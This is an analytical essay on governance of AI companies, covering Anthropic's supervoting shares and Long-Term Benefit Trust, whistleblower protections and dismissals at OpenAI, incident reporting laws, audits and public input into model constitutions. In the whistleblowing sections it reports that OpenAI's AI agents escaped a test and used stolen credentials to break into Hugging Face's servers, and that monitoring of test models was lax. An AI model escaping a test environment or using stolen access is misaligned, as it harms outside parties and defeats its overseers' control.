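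The founders' financial stake is small by comparison. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own roughly 10% between them. (*Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) gave an earlier estimate of about 2% for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, somewhat more than this calculation gives.) Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% in total. Ten-vote shares would then give them 17% of the votes, but the Class F share keeps them at 50.1%.

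Amodei doesn't control that share alone, so his position is weaker than Zuckerberg's or Musk's. A majority of the founders has to agree on how to vote it, and if they can't, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. All seven founders are still involved, so Amodei needs three others, one of whom could be his sister Daniela, the company's president.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes four of the company's seven directors. The founders' votes normally decide the other three seats, which isn't enough to control the board. Public shareholders can buy most of the company and still be unable to elect a director.

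A majority of Anthropic's board could dismiss Dario Amodei, and the four directors chosen by the trust would be enough. But if the trust chooses one of the four, the "designated" director, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a staff vote, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, adds that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq companies generally need an independent committee to nominate directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

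So the trust and the founders can each count on three seats, and the staff may decide who holds the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back, whereas Anthropic's staff might need only to vote.

The trust's empty board seat also matters. When Anthropic filed for its flotation, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, and the other directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at an investment firm. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says the chief executive could break a three-three tie under the rules that applied before the flotation. If that rule still applies, the trust's directors can't outvote the chief executive until the trust fills the seat or another director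 sides with them. However, Razavi owed her seat to investors, and directors don't always vote with whoever elected them.

The trust has less influence over a particular release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They would have to persuade the directors to intervene or replace them with directors who would, and the model could be released before they finished. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, both elected by the trust, but the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

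Money would also affect such a decision. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. With $131 billion in hand, the company could afford to delay a model by a few months. Directors who wanted to hold back its main products for longer would have to explain how it would pay for those commitments.

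### Who can remove the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the trustees now choose their own successors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement, called the arrangement an experiment and described a "failsafe" by which large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the terms, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything investors disliked.

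Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so some of the terms are still private. Its charter, as it stood in October 2026, gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so loops infers that any such power must be in the agreement. The flotation may have helped the trust, because if the founders' 50.1% counts towards the supermajority, outside investors can't reach it without them. But the same votes would make it easier for the founders to abolish the trust with some investors' help.

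There is a respectable argument for the failsafe that lets a supermajority of investors terminate Anthropic's trust. Fortune reports that Jesse Fried, a legal scholar, criticizes arrangements in which nobody can remove the guardians of a company's mission. Guardians can also be foolish or self-interested, and a group that appoints its own members may come to share the same blind spots. A paper that Fortune describes argues that Anthropic's design is better than OpenAI's because of this failsafe. But investors are most likely to want to end the trust when it is costing them money, which is also when the public may most need it. Requiring a court or regulator to approve termination would address this problem better than a shareholder vote.

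### Should founders have this much power?

Supporters of founder control argue that it protects long projects from impatient shareholders. Sonnenfeld and Tian cite Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and Sergey Brin and Larry Page at Alphabet, Google's parent company, as controllers whose long-term bets paid off.

The same protection could cover spending on safety. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion and delay a model by two months to fix a fault that will probably never cause harm. An investor who plans to sell within the year would rather it didn't. If such investors could replace the board, its directors would have to take their preference into account. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its filing, which describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

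The usual objection concerns the gap, or *wedge*, between a controller's votes and their financial stake. If Anthropic's founders keep 2% of the company, a decision that destroys $1 billion of its value will cost them about $20 million in total and other shareholders $980 million. Because other shareholders bear most of the loss, the founders lose relatively little money whether they delay a launch out of caution or pursue a vanity project.

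Sonnenfeld and Tian reply that critics have misread the classic work on the subject, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). In it, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means worried about companies with thousands of small shareholders, none of whom had enough votes to restrain a hired manager who owned no stock. Sonnenfeld and Tian argue that a dominant owner solves this problem because that owner has both the power and the motive to supervise management.

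Supervision by the owner works when the owner and the manager are different people. At Meta and SpaceX, the dominant owner is the manager, so nobody is left to supervise him. Anthropic falls between these two arrangements because seven founders share the controlling vote and a trust elects most of the board.

Founder control also protects whatever else the founder wants to do. Zuckerberg could accept a fall in Facebook use in 2018, and later reject the advice on filters, without fearing for his job. The argument from safety spending therefore depends on the founder having good judgement, and Park and colleagues found that flattery tends to make powerful people more confident in their own judgement.

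### Votes that expire

Founder control doesn't seem to hurt investors at first. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose figures Lichtenberg reports, found that dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand unequal voting rights, which may explain some of the difference. The structure is also spreading, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

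Three years is also a short time in the life of a founder-run company. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that investors valued dual-class companies more highly than similar single-class ones when they went public, but that this advantage had disappeared, on average, six to nine years later. In *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that after seven years or more, investors valued companies whose founders keep their extra votes permanently significantly less than those whose founders' extra votes expire.

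One explanation is that a founder's insight matters most when the company is young, but the founder keeps voting control after the market has changed. Another is that companies that agree to an expiry date for that control are better run in other ways. Jackson's comparison can't fully separate these explanations.

An expiry date, or *sunset*, is meant to keep the early advantage of unequal votes without the later drawbacks. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel suggested that unequal votes lapse after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders independent of the founder vote to extend them. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large investors, asked the stock exchanges to require a limit of seven years, also renewable.

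Under a seven-year limit, Zuckerberg's extra votes would have lapsed in 2019, because Meta floated in 2012. That was the year before he rejected the ban on filters. His share of the votes would have fallen to about 13%, the same as his share of the company, and shareholders could have replaced him. They probably wouldn't have wanted to, because Facebook was very profitable.

The Anthropic founders' Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, which could take decades. The trust's share has no expiry, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Shareholders would gain a say over the other seats slowly because, as KSL reports, the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms. With seven directors, no more than three would normally face election in one year, fewer than the four needed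 for a majority.

### Shareholders are not the public

These studies measure how founder control affects a company's value. They can't show whether users or neighbours are better off, because a harmful product can be very profitable. A leader may be insulated from shareholders, from the people the company affects, or from both, and making a leader more accountable to shareholders doesn't necessarily help those people.

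Giving shareholders power over the chief executive can make things worse. Zuckerberg reportedly pressed Instagram to meet Wall Street's expectations even though he held a majority of the votes. A chief executive whom shareholders could dismiss would have had more reason to apply that pressure.

Shareholders do care about harm when the company is likely to pay for it. Suppose a feature brings in $500 million of profit and does $2 billion of harm to users, and p is the chance that the company eventually has to compensate them in full. On average, shareholders gain from dropping the feature only if p × $2 billion is more than $500 million, which means when

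p > 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%

If the chance is 10%, giving shareholders more votes makes the company more likely to keep the feature. If a law or a run of successful lawsuits raised the chance to 40%, shareholders would side with users, without any change in who holds the votes. Meta's settlement with the states is so small beside its revenue that investors have little reason to demand a safer product.

In its announcement of the trust, Anthropic argues that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over their terms, but the general public can't because it has no contract with the company. This is a good reason to want directors who answer to someone other than shareholders, though the argument overstates how much bargaining power users have on a platform they feel unable to leave.

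As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Investors would therefore find it hard to sue the directors for putting safety ahead of profit. But the company acknowledges that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that its legal status doesn't make directors accountable to anyone else. A family living beside a data centre couldn't sue the directors for ignoring its interests, however strong its case. Under Delaware law, even stockholders of a listed company can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

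The trustees are supposed to fill this gap, and they have no money in Anthropic to lose by doing so. Their backgrounds in global health, national security, central banking and physics suit the work Anthropic had in mind. The company expected the trust to deal mainly with extreme events, such as catastrophic risks from a future model, and to stay out of day-to-day decisions, which would probably include whether to deploy a chatbot that flatters lonely users.

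Nobody outside the company can make the trustees pay attention to a problem. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic and large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust's obligations. The trustees choose one another, so people harmed by a product can't vote them out for neglecting the harm. If workers or users elected some of the directors, they could vote those directors out. Like any board, the trustees can act only on problems they have heard about.

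## Can staff and outside auditors get warnings to those who can act?

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, although this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI backed down in response to press coverage, and that the law would have given him little protection.

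### What it costs to speak up

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that *vest*, or become fully theirs, over several years. An employee who loses the job usually forfeits any unvested shares. Suppose an engineer has $2 million still to vest and thinks giving a warning carries a 10% risk of dismissal. The warning would then cost the engineer $200,000 on average, while most of the people it would help are strangers. Under OpenAI's terms, Kokotajlo stood to lose even shares that had already vested.

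Confidentiality agreements add the risk of a lawsuit. Few companies build the most advanced models, so an engineer distrusted by one has few others to apply to. Seniority may offer little protection. Stars and Stripes (2024) cites a Washington Post report that senior leaders at OpenAI had raised fears of retaliation by Sam Altman before the board dismissed him in 2023.

Good figures on silence in AI companies are scarce. The most quoted one comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so it would also count someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass. Agencies also publish surveys like this to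 attract attention, and "AI workers" is a much broader category than the staff of a few leading labs. As reasons for staying quiet, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. These answers are more believable than the 82% figure because they fit the incentives.

Writer, a company that sells AI software, surveyed 2,400 executives and employees in the UK. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour, while 90% of executives believed their staff were comfortable doing so. The executives could be right about the other seven in ten, but the employees who felt unsafe may be the ones with something to report.

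The evidence on what happens to people who do speak up is better, though it concerns fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became known, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Financial rewards can therefore offset the fear of retaliation. They would be harder to arrange for AI safety, because preventing a disaster doesn't produce recovered money to share.

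AI staff sometimes speak out in large numbers. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, because a company can't easily fire them all.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to TechRepublic, it appeared about two weeks after OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements became public. The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks than outsiders do, and that confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the company that may be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, but many of the dangers that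 worried the signatories came from legal activity.

The signatures show some of the fear. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The only current employee of any company who gave a name worked at Google DeepMind.

The letter's signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information after other processes have failed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger body of information that is merely not public.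 Under that distinction, an employee could reveal that the company had skipped a safety test without revealing how the model works.

A company could object that an employee who has just lost an argument is a poor judge of whether the process failed. People might also be less frank in meetings if anyone present can publish what they say. The signatories partly accepted these concerns, agreeing that staff should use an anonymous internal route before going public if an adequate one exists.

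OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' equity, and the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only leading AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. California then wrote parts of the letter's first two requests into law. But apparent retaliation continued. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like this is retaliation.

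### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an AI evaluation organisation, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI fired both of them in the autumn, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

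When The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company called it a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

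The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI blamed the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that she had asked the IT department to remove the access and that it had failed to. They said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. They also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

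Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them routinely. The three researchers concede that they worked closely with outsiders on sensitive subjects, so a careful company might well have asked questions. But they say OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation after it had begun. If so, they may have broken a rule that nobody had written down when they acted. Dated copies of the policies would help settle this, as would a comparison with how OpenAI treated employees who mishandled information unrelated to safety.

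The dismissals can frighten colleagues whichever account is true. Suppose an employee used to think there was a 10% chance that OpenAI punishes people for candour. Suppose also that dismissals like these have a 60% chance of happening at a company that does and a 10% chance at one that doesn't. The employee should now believe that the chance is

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows how a company could fire three people for good reasons and still make everyone else less willing to speak up. Naming the rule they broke would limit the damage, because other employees would know how to avoid breaking it. Companies have reasons to keep such details private, including the risk of a lawsuit, but secrecy makes it harder for staff to know what they can safely say.

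### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most detailed rules. It protects every employee of a frontier AI developer who reports a violation of the law itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that reports of a danger that breaks no law are protected only if they come from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who belongs to that group, so an engineer may not know whether they are covered. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

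The danger has to involve a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. A warning that a chatbot flatters people with delusions would probably not qualify, and neither would the objections of Meta's staff to romantic chatbots. Most of the warnings in the well-documented cases concerned similar harms, spread over many users at different times.

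According to the text FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee may take a qualifying concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. An OpenAI researcher who warned METR of a catastrophic risk could not rely on this provision for protection, even if METR was the organisation best able to understand the warning.

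Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, according to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share that report with the person accused. This process lets warnings bypass the managers in between, but it can be slow. A concern that arrives midway through the quarter may wait six weeks to reach the board, whereas OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, an employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer.

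In New York, staff depend mainly on the state's general labour law for protection. It covers current and former employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger involves no illegal act. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds duties for the companies.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and creates confidential reporting channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law closely follows California's definitions but sets stronger duties for internal reporting. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception to the rule that states protect only reports of lawbreaking. Illinois is another exception,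 because since 2025 its general whistleblower law has covered reports to a supervisor, a board member or a public agency about substantial and specific dangers.

The European Union protects more kinds of people, but for a narrower range of disclosures. Its whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. They can report inside the company or to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports through an online tool. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, which is close to the most contentious request in the 2024 letter. But it covers only breaches of the law, so an employee who reports a legal but dangerous decision may have no protection.

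Congress is considering a broader rule. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger nationwide, and a version that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 would include contractors. Sayidali and colleagues think this is the strongest proposal, partly because it would also protect employees who report dangers that aren't catastrophic.

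### Incident reports

Companies must also report some incidents themselves, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for an employee to risk reporting them. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives California's reporting deadlines, and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* gives the deadlines in the Illinois bill.

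| Law | Who receives the company's report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |

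These reports mostly arrive after something has gone wrong. California's legislators also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, so the state may never hear about certain near misses. That is a significant loss, because near misses can reveal a danger without causing harm. An outside body that knew about the foam strike before *Columbia*'s last flight might have asked why the shuttles were still flying.

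A company also decides whether an event counts as an incident. Staff could report an incident the company left out, so incident reporting still depends partly on whistleblowers.

### Auditors who depend on the company

The Illinois law will require large developers to pay for annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in the United States. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes them as compliance audits, so a company could pass while releasing a product that harms people in a way the law doesn't cover. But an auditor can discover that staff never ran a test the company promised to run, and the published report, even with parts blacked out, could alert directors and regulators to the lapse.

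An auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to please the client as Prendergast's analyst has to please the boss. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of the readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

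The same reform would be worth trying for AI audits, though it might work less well. A second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so there might not be many auditors to draw from at random.

Auditors also need to know what is happening inside the company. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI invited it to, and in September 2026 Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep that promise and said they feared the company would use their dismissal to restrict METR. Evaluators learn a lot from informal conversations with staff. If employees think they could be fired for talking to evaluators,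 the evaluators may get little more than the documents the company chooses to provide.

### Do hotlines and safety officers work?

The best field evidence on internal reporting comes from a company that runs hotlines for other firms. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports from its American clients. Companies whose staff used the system one standard deviation more went on to have about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and pay 20% less in settlements over three years.

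This suggests that a leader should worry about a hotline that nobody uses, but it doesn't prove that hotlines prevent harm, because well-run companies may have both more trusting staff and fewer lawsuits. Most of the reports concerned ordinary workplace complaints, such as harassment, where the person reporting knows that something is wrong. An engineer who is uneasy about a model may not think of that as something to report to a hotline. Anonymity also gives little protection in a small team. If only five people know about a failed test, the manager has a one in five chance of guessing who reported it.

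Telling everyone that safety is their responsibility has a different weakness, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann set out in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose n colleagues know about a danger. Each of them gains b if anybody reports it, and whoever reports it pays a cost c. In equilibrium, each stays silent with a probability q that makes speaking and waiting equally attractive, so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that nobody reports the danger is then

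qⁿ = (c/b)ⁿ⁄⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

If the person who reports a problem loses half as much as each person gains from the report, the chance that nobody reports it is 25% with two colleagues and 46% with ten. More witnesses make silence more likely because each can hope that somebody else will take the risk.

Giving one person the job of reporting dangers avoids this problem, but it matters whom that person reports to. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared banks during the crisis of 2007–08. Share returns were better at banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board than at banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. The cautious boards that set up this arrangement might have done better anyway, and the study measured returns to shareholders, not harm to the public. Even so, the finding is a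 reason to doubt arrangements like OpenAI's, in which the Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive.

### Speaking last, and arguing on request

A leader can make it easier for others to disagree by waiting to speak. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, Flowers (1977) trained some leaders to state their preferred solution at the start of a team discussion, and others to hold back and encourage every member to talk. Teams with the second kind of leader suggested more solutions and brought up more of the facts they had been given. Because those leaders both held back and encouraged others to talk, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from speaking last. Waiting to speak also can't work if everyone already knows the leader's opinion, as people at Meta knew what Mark Zuckerberg thought about restricting expression.

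Some companies appoint a *devil's advocate* to argue against the favoured plan in meetings. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups with devil's advocates made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. People in the consensus groups enjoyed the work more and accepted their group's decision more readily, which may be why managers prefer consensus.

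The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-playing could replace real disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a person who sincerely disagreed with a group to a person assigned to argue the same position. The group either did not know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the arguments, or knew that it was the opposite. The sincere dissenter did more to stimulate good solutions than the devil's advocate did in any of these versions. In a companion experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

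A leader who tells a genuine sceptic to "play devil's advocate for us" may weaken the objection, because the group can treat it as a performance. It would be better to ask the sceptic what conditions would make the launch safe, and then check whether those conditions hold.

But these experiments gave groups a sincere dissenter who had nothing to lose. In a company where an employee who objects risks losing $2 million of shares, the alternative to an appointed critic may be no critic at all. The appointment also gives some protection to someone who privately agrees with the criticism. A company could therefore use devil's advocates while it tries to make sincere objections safer, as long as nobody treats the exercise as proof that the plan survived real opposition.

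### When the warning arrives and nothing happens

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. Constantin takes this account from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent Altman in October 2026, which relies on The New York Times. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitoring software, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Hindsight makes such a test easier to pass, but if the result is roughly right, better monitoring could have given staff more than a day to intervene.

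These two employees, like the Meta staff who opposed the cosmetic-surgery filters, had already reached people with the power to act, so a hotline would not have helped them. Under SB 53, either warning would have gone to the directors if it met the law's threshold, but directors whom the chief executive can replace could do little in response.

Employees can then take their warnings outside the company. A researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and posted a letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with getting three senators who had disagreed about AI to support the same bill. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that warnings from several insiders that week prompted one House Democrat to call for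 Congress to "act with urgency". In Hirschman's terms, a public resignation combines exit with voice. It can pressure a leader whom no colleague can overrule, but support from three senators doesn't stop a launch, and the company loses someone who was willing to object.

An internal warning can still matter later if the leader ignores it. A Meta vice president told Zuckerberg "for the record" that lifting the filter ban was wrong, and states later used her warning as evidence against the company. A dated warning makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance in court, and so more likely that it will have to pay for the harm. A leader who understands this may take written objections more seriously, or may ask people to stop writing them down.

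## Can users and other affected people be given a say?

Employees can warn a leader about harm to other people, but a company can also hear from those people directly or let them make some of the decisions. In Anthropic's late-2025 survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts.

The main ways of giving people a say transfer very different amounts of power. The table starts with the weakest.

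| Mechanism | Who takes part | What they decide | Must the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Usually 500 to 1,500 members of the public | Nothing, but they give opinions | No |
| Adjudication | Experts on a board that the company funds | Whether a particular post stays up | Yes, for that post |
| User votes | Any user | Whether to accept new terms | Only if enough users vote |
| Board seats | Directors whom workers or users elect | Strategy, jointly with other directors | Yes, if they win the vote |
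| Legal duties | Legislators, regulators and courts | What the company owes people | Yes |

### A constitution by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a *constitution*, a written set of principles. In the original method, software compares pairs of replies, and training favours the one that fits the principles better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write a constitution.

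The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 proposals after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything their training method couldn't achieve, such as a rule that the AI should report crimes.

To choose among them, the researchers used the votes to sort participants into two groups with different opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

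score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement reaches if 85% of each group agrees with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' approval rates partly addresses this. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B, and 95% of A but only 50% of B like a rule. Then 80% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48 and fails. The objection is much stronger for smaller minorities. Suppose a rule harms people with a rare disability, who make up 2% of each group. If everyone else likes the rule, it scores 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96 and passes.

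Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The models did about equally well on language and maths, and people who chatted with both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists accept that it was real, whereas the other model refused to answer.

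So public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is less certain that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct test of whether it followed the principles.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Law professor Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that this means the other half diverged. That probably overstates the disagreement, since people who never proposed a principle might still accept it.

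The public's constitution never governed a commercial product. Anthropic took one principle from the research, about respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024. In January 2026 it published a new 79-page constitution, which, as Abiri points out, doesn't mention the experiment. Even a publicly controlled constitution might not cover everyone Claude affects, because Anthropic has said models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same document.

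Anthropic has since consulted narrower groups. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes meetings with clergy, academics and ethics specialists from over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these meetings might inform the constitution. One session gave it the idea for a tool that reminds Claude of its ethical commitments during a task. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, though pausing alone may account for some of the improvement. The participants were experts on good character, and Anthropic didn't choose them to represent the people its models affect.

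### OpenAI asks a thousand people

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It later ran its own pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller attempt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time.

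That figure may make the written rules look better than they are. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have favoured replies that people like even where the rules were vague. The disagreements are more informative. They clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

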